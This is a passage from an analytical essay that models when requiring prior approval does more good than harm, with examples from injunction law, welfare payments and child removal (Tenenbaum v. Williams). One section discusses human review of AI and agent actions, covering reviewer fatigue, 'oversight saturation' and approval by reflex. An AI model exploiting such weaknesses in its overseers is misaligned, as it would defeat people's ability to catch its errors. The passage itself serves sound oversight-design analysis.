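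Hoffmann (2009), in *National Commercial Bank Jamaica Ltd v Olint Corp Ltd*, said that the court should take the course likely to cause "the least irremediable prejudice to one party or the other". Olint ran services for an investment club that newspapers had accused of being a pyramid scheme, and its bank wanted to close its accounts. The trial judge saw an injunction as forcing the bank to do something, so the judge required a high degree of assurance that granting it was right, and refused it. The Jamaican Court of Appeal saw it as stopping the bank from doing something, so it required only a serious issue to try and granted the injunction.

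Hoffmann, writing for the Privy Council in London, called arguments over this classification barren and told judges to look at the practical consequences. His reasoning also applies to an agency that requires approval to stop a benefit but not to let it lapse. He accepted that orders to do something often carry a greater risk of irremediable harm, so the labels may be a rough guide. The Privy Council had already found that Olint had no case to try, so his remarks were not needed for the result. The English Court of Appeal nevertheless used his test in *Yodel Delivery Network v Corlett* in 2025.

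### Why only the uncompensated part counts

When deciding whether to grant a preliminary injunction, courts do not count losses that a later payment will compensate, because the party who wins at trial will recover them whatever the judge decides now. Bray (2026), in *Preliminary Injunctions on a Blank Slate*, adds that judges can predict irreparable losses with more confidence, since these usually begin before judgment.

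Leaving out compensable losses can reverse a decision. Suppose a mistaken injunction would cost a manufacturer $20 million, and a bond would repay $18 million of it. A mistaken refusal would cost its distributor $5 million, none of it recoverable. The threshold for granting the injunction is 20/25, or 80%, if the judge compares total losses, but 2/7, or about 29%, if she compares only unrecoverable losses.

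A loss should count as repairable only if somebody will actually pay for it. Hoffmann told courts to consider how likely each party is to be able to pay an award, and the distributor in Posner's case won largely because the manufacturer could not have paid one. Hill quotes Lord Denning objecting to a plaintiff being denied one kind of interim order "just because he is poor". Granting the order is fair to the plaintiff, but it leaves the defendant with a loss that a richer plaintiff would have paid for.

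Public agencies need to be more careful than courts here, because compensation moves a loss to whoever pays. In a lawsuit, the side that turned out to be wrong pays, but when a welfare agency writes off a mistaken payment, taxpayers bear the cost, or other claimants do if the budget is fixed. Bray concedes that a court could count all social costs, including those it can remedy later. An agency should probably count at least the money it will never recover, even though no single person is left much worse off.

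Bray and Lichtman disagree about which part of the calculation deserves more trust. Lichtman thinks a judge's prediction of who will win is the most reliable input, because judges are trained to assess legal arguments and have only a vague idea of the harms. Bray thinks these early predictions are full of error, because judges have an incomplete record and lean too heavily on their first impressions. He would have judges look mainly at the irreparable harms. Which of them is right about an approving officer depends on the job. A benefits officer can often check quickly whether a tenant qualifies, while a social worker may know that an injury would be terrible but have little idea how likely it is.

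### Whether undeserved gains should count

Lichtman argues that courts count the losses from a mistaken ruling but ignore the gains. If a judge wrongly refuses to stop a rival from using a patented process, the patent holder suffers a loss and the rival enjoys a gain that the law never meant it to have. Lichtman would count that gain too if it can't be reversed. In his version, a court should grant the injunction when *P* × (*H*p + *B*d) exceeds (1 − *P*) × (*H*d + *B*p), where *B*d is the defendant's undeserved gain from a wrongful refusal and *B*p is the plaintiff's undeserved gain from a wrongful injunction.

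Lichtman is mainly concerned with incentives. A rival who expects to profit from infringing while the case is pending has less reason to invent a different process. Similarly, the prospect of profiting from a mistaken injunction encourages patent holders to sue over doubtful patents. Lichtman argues that private gains can lead people to behave in ways that harm everyone else, so he rejects the reply that these gains are harmless windfalls.

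Ben-Shahar (2007), in *Against Irreparable Benefits*, objects that courts already count these gains. In his example, a patent holder earns $100 with an injunction and $40 without one, while a rival earns nothing with the injunction and $25 without it. The injunction's harm to the rival is the same $25 the rival would gain without it, so he fears that weighing gains as well as harms repeats the same comparison.

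Suppose nobody can repair any of the sums in this example. If we count only harms, a wrongful refusal costs $60 and a wrongful injunction costs $25, so the threshold is 25/85, or about 29%. Under Lichtman's formula, each mistake comes to $85, and the threshold rises to 50%. It rises because the patent holder's $60 loss and $60 gain belong to different mistakes. The loss occurs if the patent is good and the court refuses the injunction, and the gain occurs if the patent is bad and the court grants it. Counting every harm twice would leave the threshold at 29%.

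Ben-Shahar's other criticisms are more persuasive. He points out that gains are generally easier to undo, because a court can see what an infringer sold but has to guess what the patent holder would have sold. He also argues that a court can deal with incentives by measuring harm properly. If the rival could have developed a lawful product worth $15, only $10 of its $25 loss was unavoidable, and the threshold falls to 10/70, or about 14%.

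Replying to Lichtman in *The Relative Weight of Irreparable Benefits*, Petty (2007) accepts that gains count but would give them less weight than losses. He cites evidence that people dislike a loss about twice as much as they like an equal gain. In one experiment, students given a mug typically wanted $5.25 to sell it, while students without one would pay no more than about $2.25 to $2.75. He also compares injunctions with criminal trials, where convicting an innocent person is a worse mistake than acquitting a guilty one. If gains count half as much as losses, the threshold in Ben-Shahar's example is about 43%.

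The mug experiments are weak support for this because they show how people price an object they have just received. It doesn't follow that a public body should care less about a person who never got what she was owed. An eligible tenant whose rent assistance arrives too late has lost her home, even if in one sense she only missed a gain. Petty's comparison with criminal trials is better support because it concerns how bad each mistake is, not how people feel about it.

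Undeserved gains will matter little in most decisions that need approval. If a violent father keeps his daughter at home for another month because an officer was slow, he gains something he had no right to, but the reason to regret the delay is her injuries. Gains matter more in payment schemes, where an agency that pays first and rarely recovers mistaken payments may attract false claims. The agency should include that effect in *A*.

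### Losses with no common scale

The threshold depends on a ratio, so it assumes that *A* and *W* can be measured in the same units. That is hard to accept when one error leaves a girl dead and the other takes her away from parents who would never have hurt her. Sunstein (2010), in *Irreversibility*, notes that people sometimes call a loss irreversible because it differs in kind from other losses, and is perhaps unique. According to Comparative Patent Remedies, he also suggests that before courts treat such a loss as irreparable, they may also need to claim that they do not know how to value it and will not know later.

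Lichtman is more sceptical. He thinks most irreparable harms are merely hard to price. If a court wrongly stops an activist from holding one demonstration, the activist would often accept enough money to hold ten the following week. That seems right for many lawsuits, but much less plausible for the death of a child. The distinction matters because officials can work with a range of values if a ratio exists but is unknown, whereas every figure in that range is wrong if there is no ratio.

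One can calculate a break-even ratio, which is how much worse one error would have to be than the other to change the decision. Acting has the lower expected loss when *W*/*A* is greater than (1 − *p*)/*p*. Suppose, for simplicity, that the girl's father will either kill her or do her no harm. If the chance that he will kill her is 10%, removing her is right if her death would be more than nine times as bad as a needless removal. Most people could agree to that without deciding whether the true figure is 20 or 2,000. If the chance is 1%, the break-even ratio is 99, and agreement becomes harder.

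If everyone involved puts the ratio somewhere between 10 and 100, the threshold lies between about 1% and 9%. Above 9% they all favour removing the girl, and below 1% they all favour leaving her at home. In between, they disagree even if they agree on every fact, and more evidence about the father will help only if it moves the probability out of that range. The method fails if nobody can tell a 1% risk from a 9% one, which seems likely for rare events. It is also no use to a person who thinks that no number of broken families could be compared with a death.

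Minimax regret, a rule proposed by the statistician Leonard Savage, doesn't require probabilities. The official considers how much worse each option could turn out than the best choice she could have made, and picks the option for which that difference is smallest. At worst, she needlessly breaks up a family by removing the girl, or fails to prevent the girl's death by leaving her there. Under this rule, she should remove the girl if she judges the death to be worse, and she doesn't have to say by how much.

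This rule gives an answer even when the official has no idea how likely the danger is, but it gives the same answer when she knows the danger is very unlikely. A vague telephone call from a neighbour would justify removal, since a death would still be possible. The rule also undervalues holding measures. Nightly visits might greatly reduce the danger, but the girl could still die, so in the worst case visiting is no better than doing nothing. For two options, minimax regret gives the same result as treating the danger as 50% likely, and even weak evidence would be a better guide than that assumption.

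An official could instead give one harm absolute priority, so that no amount of the other could outweigh it. If preventing death always comes first, the threshold falls to zero, and because no home is perfectly safe, the official would have to remove every child. This assumes that children never die in care. If they might, she has to compare the chance of death at home with the chance of death in care, and a difference of one in a million would decide the case, regardless of the effect on the family. Giving absolute priority to never breaking up a safe family is no better, because the threshold rises to 1 and she could act only when certain.

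Absolute priority works well only when the more important harm is equally likely under both options, so that the choice can be based on the lesser harm. A defender might apply the priority only to risks above some minimum, such as 5%. That avoids the absurd results, but the outcome then depends largely on where the minimum is set. Whoever sets it at 5% instead of 1% has decided how much risk to a child is worth accepting to keep families together, which is the comparison that the priority was supposed to avoid.

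Of these methods, break-even ratios seem the most useful, because with them people can use the evidence and see where their disagreement would change the decision. Minimax regret is worth considering when nobody knows anything about the probabilities, but an approval officer reviewing an application usually knows something about them.

### Precaution against both errors

Under a precautionary principle, decision-makers should act to prevent a serious or irreversible harm before they have proof that it will happen. The principle is an attractive argument for prior approval, since an official who cannot rule out a disastrous mistake should perhaps not act. But Sunstein has argued that a strong version of the principle, applied consistently, forbids every option when each carries a serious risk. A social worker who must avoid any choice that might irreversibly harm a child could neither remove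 the child from home nor leave her there, since either might cause such harm.

People often fail to notice this because they apply the principle only to the harm they have in mind, and their choice of harm determines the answer. A committee worried about wrongful removals will see precaution as a reason for more checks before a child is removed, while one that has just investigated a child's death will see it as a reason for fewer.

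Sunstein still defends a narrower precautionary principle in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*. It is based on option value, as in the redwood case, and holds that regulators should pay something to be able to prevent an irreversible harm later. A defender of precaution can reply that when both courses threaten irreversible harm, this principle does not have to forbid both. The official can apply it by looking for a third course that keeps both options open, such as a night-time visit to the house, and accepting that it costs more.

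That answers the charge of paralysis when a holding measure exists. When none does, the defender can say that precaution applies only to dangers with some real evidence behind them. If the tenant has an eviction hearing on Wednesday, and the only argument against paying her is that claimants sometimes lie, the evidence supports precaution only against the eviction. This reading of the principle is sensible, but it does not help when there is good evidence of both dangers. The official then has to judge how likely and how bad each harm would be, which leads back to *p*, *A* and *W*. Precaution may still affect the answer by giving extra weight to catastrophic losses, but waiting can cause a catastrophe as easily as acting can.

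### Whether one person bears both errors

It also matters who would suffer each loss. In Pauker and Kassirer's clinic, the same patient would be harmed by either error. In Posner's courtroom, wrongly refusing an injunction hurts the plaintiff, while wrongly granting one hurts the defendant. The same arithmetic is therefore easier to justify in the clinic.

A patient can set the ratio herself. Djulbegovic and colleagues discuss people who have had a blood clot in a vein and must decide whether to stay on drugs that help prevent another clot but can cause serious bleeding. Suppose the drugs cut the risk of another clot by 80% and cause a serious bleed in 2% of patients. If a patient thinks a bleed is as bad as another clot, the drugs are worth taking when her risk of a clot without them is above 2.5%, which is 2% divided by 0.8. If she thinks a bleed is twice as bad, the threshold rises to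 5%. Two patients with the same medical history can therefore make different choices without either being mistaken. If their risk is between 2.5% and 5%, an approval rule that imposes one threshold on both will be wrong for one of them.

There is also less reason here to give extra weight to harm caused by acting, as with the unconscious patient who might die of an infection or of the drug that treats it. When a patient cannot speak for herself, her doctor can still ask what she would have wanted, though the answer will be less certain.

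When the two errors harm different people, no one person's preferences can settle how to weigh one against the other. A father may value keeping his family together far more than a small reduction in danger to his daughter, but he is not entitled to decide how much her safety is worth. Somebody has to compare one person's loss with another's, and the people who lose may reasonably object to the result.

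In the rent case, the tenant bears nearly all of the loss from waiting, while a mistaken payment costs each taxpayer almost nothing. This difference is a fair reason for a low threshold. It does not depend on favouring the poorer party as such, which Posner refused to do when comparing a large company with a small one.

The problem is harder when officials apply the threshold rule to many families. A patient who faces many medical decisions can expect the rule to leave her better off overall, because she receives both the benefits and the losses. But a family that wrongly loses a child doesn't benefit when the same policy saves other children. If wrongful removals also fall mainly on one group, such as poor families whom officials visit more often, the policy might be unfair even if it produces the smallest total loss. A fairer policy might be worth some increase in total loss, but the threshold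 formula can't determine how much.

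## What waiting for approval costs and what it gains

The action threshold compares acting with not acting at all. Under most approval rules, an official can also act later, after someone has reviewed the case. The welfare agency can still send the rent on Thursday, and a social worker can still remove a child next week. Whether such a rule does more good than harm depends on how much the review improves the decision and how much damage occurs during the wait.

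### Why waiting can be worth something

Suppose 70% of the actions an agency's software proposes are right. A wrong action does 1 unit of damage, and so does failing to take a right one. Acting on every proposal immediately gives an expected loss of 0.3 per proposal, compared with 0.7 for never acting. If the agency will know for certain by tomorrow morning which proposals are right, and nothing bad can happen overnight, it can wait, act only on the right ones and lose nothing. Waiting then reduces the expected loss by 0.3 per proposal compared with acting immediately.

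This gain is the option value that the redwood example illustrated. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, objected that studies of pollution treated uncertain outcomes as certain. Claude Henry published a result similar to theirs the same year. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, summarise the result as showing that the prospect of learning more favours delaying an irreversible all-or-nothing investment even when waiting has a cost, up to a limit. In the agency's case, that limit is 0.3 per proposal.

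Other economists later argued that the result often fails when people can choose how much to invest. Narain and colleagues reply that the real exceptions are special cases that probably matter little in practice. An approving officer mostly decides yes or no, so the original result is the relevant one.

Waiting for approval has option value only if new evidence arrives during the wait. According to the OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment*, delay gains nothing if nobody can learn what is still unknown. An officer who receives the same data as the software, and has no time to call the claimant's employer, will know little more on Thursday than the software did on Monday. She may notice something the software missed, but she could have noticed it in ten minutes on Monday, so the three days the file spent in her queue added nothing.

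### When waiting is irreversible too

The redwood argument also depends on having an option that leaves both outcomes possible, as preserving the forest does. Narain and colleagues build this into their definition. They identify the choice today that leaves the most freedom later, and ask whether the prospect of learning more moves the best choice towards it. The tenant's case has no such option, because the agency may never recover a mistaken payment and cannot undo an eviction.

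Climate economists met the same problem in the 1990s. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, describes a tension between two kinds of caution. A society that expects to learn more may want to emit less today, in case the damage proves permanent, but also to invest less in pollution control, in case the equipment proves a waste of money. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, calls the permanent damage avoided a sunk benefit and the money spent on equipment a sunk cost, and writes that the two "work in opposite directions". He reports that in Kolstad's models the prospect of learning clearly favours lower emissions only if the cost of the policy is recoverable. If part of that cost is sunk, the effect could go either way.

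Uncertainty can favor either waiting or acting immediately. In Pindyck's basic model, a government can end emissions of a pollutant at a sunk cost, while the harm done by each unit of pollution changes unpredictably. Without uncertainty, the government should act once the expected damage from further emissions equals the cost of preventing them. With uncertainty, it should wait until the damage is γ/(γ − 1) times that cost, where γ is a number above 1 that falls as uncertainty grows. At a discount rate of 4% a year, with no expected trend in the damage and annual volatility of 20%, γ is 2, so the damage should be twice the cost before the government acts. But Saphores and Carr, who study uncertainty about the environment itself, find that society should cut emissions immediately when that uncertainty is large enough. When it is small, they find no simple effect in either direction.

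An official who knows only that both courses are irreversible therefore cannot tell which to favor. She also has to estimate how large each loss is and how quickly the danger arrives. Pindyck mentions research on catastrophes that strike at random and notes that such risk works like a higher discount rate. The hazard rate has the same effect in an approval queue, because a benefit that might come too late is worth less with every hour of waiting.

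### A test for an approval rule

We can compare waiting for approval with acting at once by using the same *p*, *A* and *W* as in the action threshold. We also need the chance that the harm strikes during the wait, *q* = 1 − e^(−*ht*), where *h* is the hazard rate and *t* is the approval time. The reviewer stops a share *s* of unwarranted actions and wrongly refuses a share *f* of warranted ones.

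Acting at once has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*A*, as before. Under approval, some unwarranted actions still get past the reviewer, which costs (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)*A*. Warranted actions can now fail as well. Either the harm strikes before the reviewer decides, with probability *q*, or it does not and the reviewer wrongly refuses, with probability (1 − *q*)*f*. Approval has the lower expected loss when

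(1 − *p*)*sA* > *pW*[*q* + (1 − *q*)*f*].

The left side is the damage the reviewer prevents, and the right side is the damage caused by delay and wrongful refusal. Premise 4 of the objection is true for any class of cases where the right side is larger.

Let *p* be 0.7, *s* be 0.6 and *f* be 0.05, with *A* and *W* both 1 and a hazard rate of 1% an hour. The left side is then 0.3 × 0.6, or 0.18. The two sides are equal when *q* is about 0.218, which means a wait of about 24.6 hours.

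Out of 1,000 proposals, 700 are warranted and 300 are not. An agency that acts on all of them immediately incurs 300 losses, one for each unwarranted action. With a one-hour review, 120 unwarranted actions still go through, about 7 people suffer the harm while they wait, and the reviewer wrongly refuses about 35 others. That reduces the total to about 162. With a two-day review, her decisions are just as accurate, but about 267 people suffer the harm before she reaches their files, and she wrongly refuses about 22 others. The total rises to about 409, which is worse than acting on every proposal without review.

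The break-even wait in general is

*t* = (1/*h*) × ln[(1 − *f*)/(1 − *R*)], where *R* = (1 − *p*)*sA*/(*pW*).

This holds as long as *R* lies between *f* and 1. The acceptable wait is proportional to *h*, so a danger that arrives ten times as fast shortens it from about 25 hours to two and a half, and one that arrives ten times as slowly extends it to about ten days. A single deadline for every kind of request will therefore suit few of them.

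The acceptable wait also depends heavily on *s*, as these figures show with everything else unchanged:

| Share of unwarranted actions stopped | Longest wait at which approval pays |
|---|---|
| 100% | 50.8 hours |
| 90% | 43.6 hours |
| 60% | 24.6 hours |
| 30% | 8.6 hours |
| 12% | 9 minutes |
| 0% | none |

A reviewer who approves everything stops nothing and wrongly refuses nothing, so *s* and *f* are both zero, but cases are still delayed. With a one-hour wait, about 7 people in every 1,000 cases suffer a harm that the agency could have prevented. Shortening the wait to a minute reduces that harm, but the review has no benefit in either case.

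Real reviewers can come close to this. Spanish police officers followed the VioGén algorithm's recommendation in 95% of cases. If officers overruled 5% of the proposals in the example and were right every time, they would stop 50 of the 300 unwarranted actions, which makes *s* about 17%. Even then, approval would be worthwhile only if the wait were no longer than about seven hours.

Someone who thinks harm done counts three times as much as harm allowed can set *A* to 3, which raises the action threshold to 75%. The proposals have only a 70% chance of being warranted, so an agency without reviewers should now drop them. Review is better than dropping them only if the wait is shorter than about 61 hours. The test above gives a limit of about 142 hours because it compares review with acting on the proposals, so it applies only when *p* is above the action threshold. Below the threshold, approval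 has to be better than doing nothing, which requires *pW*(1 − *q*)(1 − *f*) to exceed (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)*A*.

### What the test leaves out

The formula assumes that the harm is a single event that is equally likely in every hour. That fits the case of the child at risk of a sudden attack. For the deteriorating patient, *W* should grow with the wait, and for the tenant, *q* should jump from near 0 to near 1 at the eviction.

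Using the same *W* for delay and refusal assumes that a refused person will eventually suffer the harm, but some dangers pass. If a violent father is about to leave the country, refusing to remove his daughter may do less damage on average than the formula implies, and the term for wrongful refusals should be smaller.

Waiting times also vary. If they follow an exponential distribution, with most waits short and a few very long, the break-even average rises from 24.6 hours to about 28. This is because the harm can happen only once, so a very long wait adds less to the expected loss than its length suggests. The higher break-even average does not reduce the risk to people whose files take a week.

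Using a single *p* for all cases hides a more important problem. If the software is right 95% of the time, the same reviewer does net harm even with no delay, because out of 1,000 proposals she stops 30 of the 50 bad ones but refuses about 48 of the 950 good ones. She would be worth having only if the bad actions did much more damage than the refusals, or if she refused fewer good proposals. An agency could reduce the problem by sending her only the proposals on which the software has low confidence, provided that this confidence predicts its errors reasonably well.

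The test also compares prior approval with acting and never reviewing the decision afterwards. Retrospective review would lower *A* whenever the agency can still repair part of the damage, which strengthens the case for acting first. A holding measure would favor prior approval by lowering *h* while the file waits. The worked example includes neither. The formula also ignores the reviewer's salary, which is reasonable when lives are at stake but not when the agency is checking small payments.

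### How well reviewers catch mistakes

The case for prior approval depends on *s* being high, but adding a person does not always improve a decision. In *Putting a Human in the Loop*, on Oxford Law Blogs, Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova describe an experiment from autumn 2021 in which 292 students at ETH Zurich predicted how other people had done in a maths test. Each student saw a short profile and could get a recommended estimate, either from a statistical model or from other people. The researchers had matched the two sources so that their estimates were nearly identical.

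When students could adjust the recommendations, their adjustments made the final estimates less accurate. They were less likely to correct large errors than small ones, and when they did correct a large error, they tended to make a smaller adjustment.

Students guessing strangers' maths scores have little expertise and few ways to check a recommendation, so the loss of accuracy may not carry over to a benefits officer who can look up a tax record. The students also did not approve or refuse anything, so the experiment does not directly measure *s* or *f*. The failure to correct large errors is still troubling, because large errors often do the most damage in real cases.

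If that pattern holds, counting the mistakes a reviewer stops will overstate her value. Suppose 30 of the 300 unwarranted actions do 5.5 units of damage each and the other 270 do half a unit each, so the average is still 1. A reviewer who stops 60% of the minor ones and 20% of the severe ones stops 56% of the mistakes but prevents only 38% of the damage. The acceptable wait falls from about 22 hours to less than 13. The share *s* in the test should therefore measure the damage prevented rather than the number of mistakes stopped.

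Reviewers may also miss the very mistakes that software makes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) discusses security checks on software, where the chance that a flaw escapes both its maker and its checker is the product of their separate failure rates plus a covariance, which is positive when both tend to fail on the same cases. Suppose half the files are easy and half are hard. The software errs in 10% of easy files and 50% of hard ones, and the reviewer misses 20% of the errors in easy files and 60% of those in hard ones. Multiplying the average error rate of 30% by the average miss rate of 40% gives an estimate of 12% of all files with an undetected error. The true figure is 16%, because most of the software's errors are in the files where the reviewer does worst. The reviewer therefore stops about 47% of the errors, not 60%, and the acceptable wait drops from 24.6 hours to about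 17.

Ghanem adds that a person who reads the software's output before forming a judgment is no longer independent of the software. An agency could ask officers to record their own judgment first, which should raise *s* but would take longer. It could also add files with known errors to the queue to see how many the officers catch. This test would overstate their catch rate if the planted errors were easier to spot than the software's own.

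People may not even agree on what counts as a mistake. Turan labelled 125 actions by coding agents as safe, in need of approval, or forbidden, and had language models play three kinds of reviewer. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 of the actions safe, and the cautious one only 45. Agreement among the three was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Models in assigned roles are a poor substitute for real reviewers, and Turan had chosen mostly difficult actions. But in marginal cases, officers would disagree about whether a refusal counts towards *s* or *f*.

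Wrongful refusals are harder to study than wrongful approvals because an agency that refuses an action seldom finds out whether the action was warranted. Analysts may therefore be tempted to set *f* to zero, which would extend the acceptable wait in the worked example by about five hours.

### Queues and workload

The test treats *s* and *t* as separate numbers, but in a busy office they affect each other. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply a standard result from queueing theory, under which the average time a file waits before anyone opens it is

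ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + *c*²)/2 × the average time a file takes.

Here ρ is the share of the reviewers' capacity in use, and *c* measures how much review times vary. The first factor grows very fast as ρ approaches 1. Suppose a desk is open day and night, reviews take an hour on average, and *c* is 1. A request then takes about 5 hours, including the review itself, when the desk is 80% busy, 10 hours at 90%, 20 hours at 95% and 50 hours at 98%. An increase of just over 3% in the number of requests is enough to raise the load from 95% to 98%, which in the worked example changes approval from worthwhile to harmful.

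Managers who see a growing queue may tell reviewers to work faster. In Bartolucci and Vivo's theoretical model of AI-drafted work, a reviewer with a backlog can rationally check less, because each minute on one file delays all the others. She opens fewer of the low-risk and medium-risk files and spends less time on the riskier ones. Each extra minute of checking finds fewer errors than the last, so some speeding up does little damage. But missed errors come back as complaints and corrections, which join the same queue and make it longer. The size of the effect in a real office is unknown.

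Reviewers may become less careful as they tire, without meaning to. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term *oversight saturation* for a volume of agent activity that people can no longer examine properly. Repeated requests wear reviewers down until they approve by reflex, and this can go on for a long time before anything visibly fails.

Turan simulated how such fatigue would affect an approval rule. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews, then her reliability falls by two percentage points with each further review, to a floor of 20%. If the software sends her all 125 actions, 57% of the dangerous ones get through. If it sends her 64% of them, 42% of the dangerous ones get through, including those the software allows without review. Turan notes that this result depends on the assumed fatigue curve, which nobody has fitted to real reviewers.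 If people tire more slowly, or take breaks, the best share to send could be much closer to 100%. The simulation does show that adding reviews can lower *s* as well as lengthen *t*, so a rule that would pass the test for a few hundred requests might fail it for a few thousand.

An agency could respond by adjusting how many cases go to human reviewers as the queue changes. Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, prove that in their model the software should send fewer cases to people as the backlog grows and more as its reliability gets worse. These adjustments conflict when the software deteriorates during a busy week. Beyond a certain point, no rule can keep errors within the safety standard without letting the queue grow forever, and the agency needs more reviewers or fewer automated decisions.

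### How models of AI oversight price the wait

Recent formal models of AI oversight differ in whether they count this delay. *The Stochastic Gap* (Pal and Bhattacharya, 2026) assigns a cost to each decision the software makes, a higher cost to each decision a person makes, and a penalty to errors the software makes on its own. It applies this framework to records of 251,734 purchasing cases from a multinational company. Its formula has no term for time, and its estimate of how many cases end safely treats every decision sent to a person as correct. In terms of the test, the paper sets *s* to 1 and both *f* and *q* to zero, so the only remaining reason not to ask a person is the cost of her wages.

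Turan allows for fallible reviewers but assigns no penalty to delay. Letting a forbidden action through carries a penalty of 50, stopping a safe one carries a penalty of 1 for the annoyance, and stopping an action that needs approval carries none, however long the approval takes. That may be fair for a programmer's coding assistant, since a file edited an hour late is usually just as useful, but it would be a bad way to set rules for emergency rent.

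Wang and Rachev criticise earlier work for treating the cost of asking a person as fixed, and they add a congestion cost that rises with the length of the queue. They mention that delay in medicine can harm patients, but their formula expresses the cost in money, with lost customers and regulatory penalties as the main examples. The cost depends only on how many cases are waiting, so a queue of twenty tenants facing eviction would cost the same as one of twenty people who want to change their address. The model also assumes that reviewers never make mistakes.

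*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) comes closest to putting a value on each person's wait. In its model, several AI agents share one person, who can answer only one question at a time. Each task has its own cost for every period it remains unfinished, separate from the costs of interrupting the person and using her time. The idea of counting delay is not new. Wang and colleagues credit earlier researchers, including Scerri and others (2002), with modelling how uncertain human response times affect a team. In simulations, their method for deciding when to ask and which agent's question to answer first cost 18% to 31% less on average than three common rules.

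They also find that an agent with other work to do can be better off asking earlier, since it can keep working while it waits for an answer. The same is true of approval. If the welfare agency's software requests permission as soon as it finds an eviction notice, and gathers the bank details while the officer reads the file, the approval delays the payment less.

The penalty for delay in this model grows linearly with time, which approximates a constant hazard well for short waits. At a hazard of 1% an hour, the chance of harm during a one-hour wait is 0.995%, and the linear estimate is 1%. Over 48 hours, the chance is 38%, but the linear estimate is 48%. A linear penalty also cannot represent a deadline, such as the date after which a payment is useless. Wang and colleagues further assume that the person's answers are always correct. An agency that wanted to use their method for urgent payments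 would have to add the deadline and find out how often its officers are wrong.

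## Leaving a child at home or removing the child

American law generally requires officials to get a judge's approval before removing a child from home, except in emergencies. *Tenenbaum v. Williams* (1999), a decision by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, concerns how wide that exception should be.

### Sarah Tenenbaum

On Thursday, 4 January 1990, five-year-old Sarah Tenenbaum woke up crying in her kindergarten class in Brooklyn. Sarah had developmental delays and rarely spoke outside her home. Her teacher asked a series of questions, and Sarah indicated by moving her head that her father was hurting her. When the teacher asked where, she pointed to the groin of a doll. The next day she drew two figures and said a few words about her father and being hurt. The school then reported suspected abuse to the state.

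The report reached Nat Williams, a supervisor at the city's child welfare agency, at about noon on Friday. That evening he sent a newly hired caseworker, Veronica James, to the family's home, with instructions not to mention sexual abuse. James and a colleague found no marks on Sarah or her brother, and the parents signed forms giving the agency access to the children's medical records. Nobody called the doctors or contacted the agency's emergency unit, which was on call at weekends. Sarah stayed at home with the man the agency suspected.

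On Monday, James visited the school. Sarah shook her head when her teacher asked whether her father had hurt her, but she gave the same answer to every other question, including whether her mother bathed her. Williams then waited for the parents to ring him and told James to work on other cases. The parents later said nobody had asked them to ring.

At about noon on Tuesday, James took Sarah out of class without asking her parents or a judge. At a hospital, a paediatrician and a gynaecologist examined her for signs of sexual abuse. They found none, though the hospital's report said abuse could not be ruled out. Sarah was back with her parents by 8:30 that evening, and Williams marked the case "unfounded".

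Nobody had considered asking for a court order, although the agency had lawyers in the same office and the city conceded that an order would have taken no more than a day. Williams said the standard procedure was to remove children first and go to court later if the agency decided to keep them, and the city's lawyer told the appeals court that this was the policy.

The family sued. The trial judge awarded $15,000 to Sarah and $1 to each parent for the medical examination, and the Second Circuit upheld the award. Her father could not have harmed Sarah while the agency was holding her, so there was plenty of time to ask a judge before the doctors examined her. The court also sent the claim about the removal back for trial, but only against the city. It held that the caseworkers were immune because the law had not been clear in 1990.

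The court treated removing Sarah and examining her as separate actions, which approval rules can easily fail to do. If Sarah was in danger, getting her away from her father was urgent, but examining her was not. The examination was also the part most likely to do lasting harm, and both courts thought it had almost certainly injured her psychologically. When approval rules treat each step separately, an agency can take the urgent step immediately and wait for permission to do the rest.

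### The child's danger and the court's calendar

The majority held that officials may not remove a child without an order if they have reasonable time to get one safely. The mere possibility of danger is not an emergency. A judge can grant the order without hearing the parents, so officials can apply for one without warning a suspected abuser. The five days between Sarah's first disclosure and her removal did not prove that the agency had broken the law. James could lawfully have taken her at any moment when she needed protection and there was no time to find a judge. But a jury could conclude that no such moment came, since Williams wanted the examination to rule out abuse and was not rescuing Sarah from an immediate threat.

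Judge Jacobs, dissenting on this point, thought the majority had changed the meaning of an emergency. Under earlier cases, the test was whether the child was in imminent danger, and he did not think the court's availability should affect the answer. He thought Sarah's case plainly qualified because she was nearly mute but had managed to tell her teacher that her father was hurting her, and her mother worked as a nurse and could not always be home.

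Jacobs also worried about hindsight. Caseworkers handle several dangerous cases at once and must postpone some, so a plaintiff's lawyer can nearly always find a few hours when somebody might have gone to court. A caseworker who investigates for an extra day before deciding will seem to have had time to get a court order, while one who acts at once on thin evidence will not. He pointed out that the majority had criticised the agency both for being slow and for being hasty.

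The majority replied that caseworkers keep their immunity whenever competent officers could disagree about whether a removal was lawful. Jacobs doubted this would reassure them, because after *DeShaney* they could be liable under the Constitution for wrongly removing a child but not for failing to remove one. He predicted that officials would protect themselves by always waiting for an order, and that some children would stay too long with people who hurt them.

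The majority has the better argument on the legal test, because the danger to a child cannot show by itself whether there is time to ask a judge for an order. Suppose a child has a 10% chance of being hurt over the next year if she stays at home, spread evenly over the year. Waiting one day for an order then carries a risk of about 0.03%. Across 1,000 such requests, the wait would lead to less than one injury on average. If a needless removal is as bad as an injury, a judge who stopped just one needless removal among those requests, and wrongly refused none, would do more good than harm.

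Now suppose the chance of injury in the next day is 10%. The same wait would lead to about 100 injuries in 1,000 requests, and the judge would have to stop more than 100 needless removals to make up for them. Both children are in danger, but a one-day approval rule makes sense only for the first. If the order took an hour instead of a day, requiring approval might make sense for both.

Jacobs is more persuasive about how officials respond to the threat of lawsuits, although he only predicts that caseworkers will wait too long and offers no evidence that they had begun to. His worry is a good reason to make orders quick to obtain at night and at weekends, but a weaker reason to let caseworkers skip them, at least on the facts of Sarah's case. She spent four more nights at home after the school's report because of how the agency handled it, not because a judge had to approve her removal. If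 Williams had applied for an order on Monday, he could probably have had one by the time James collected her.

### Emergency removals elsewhere

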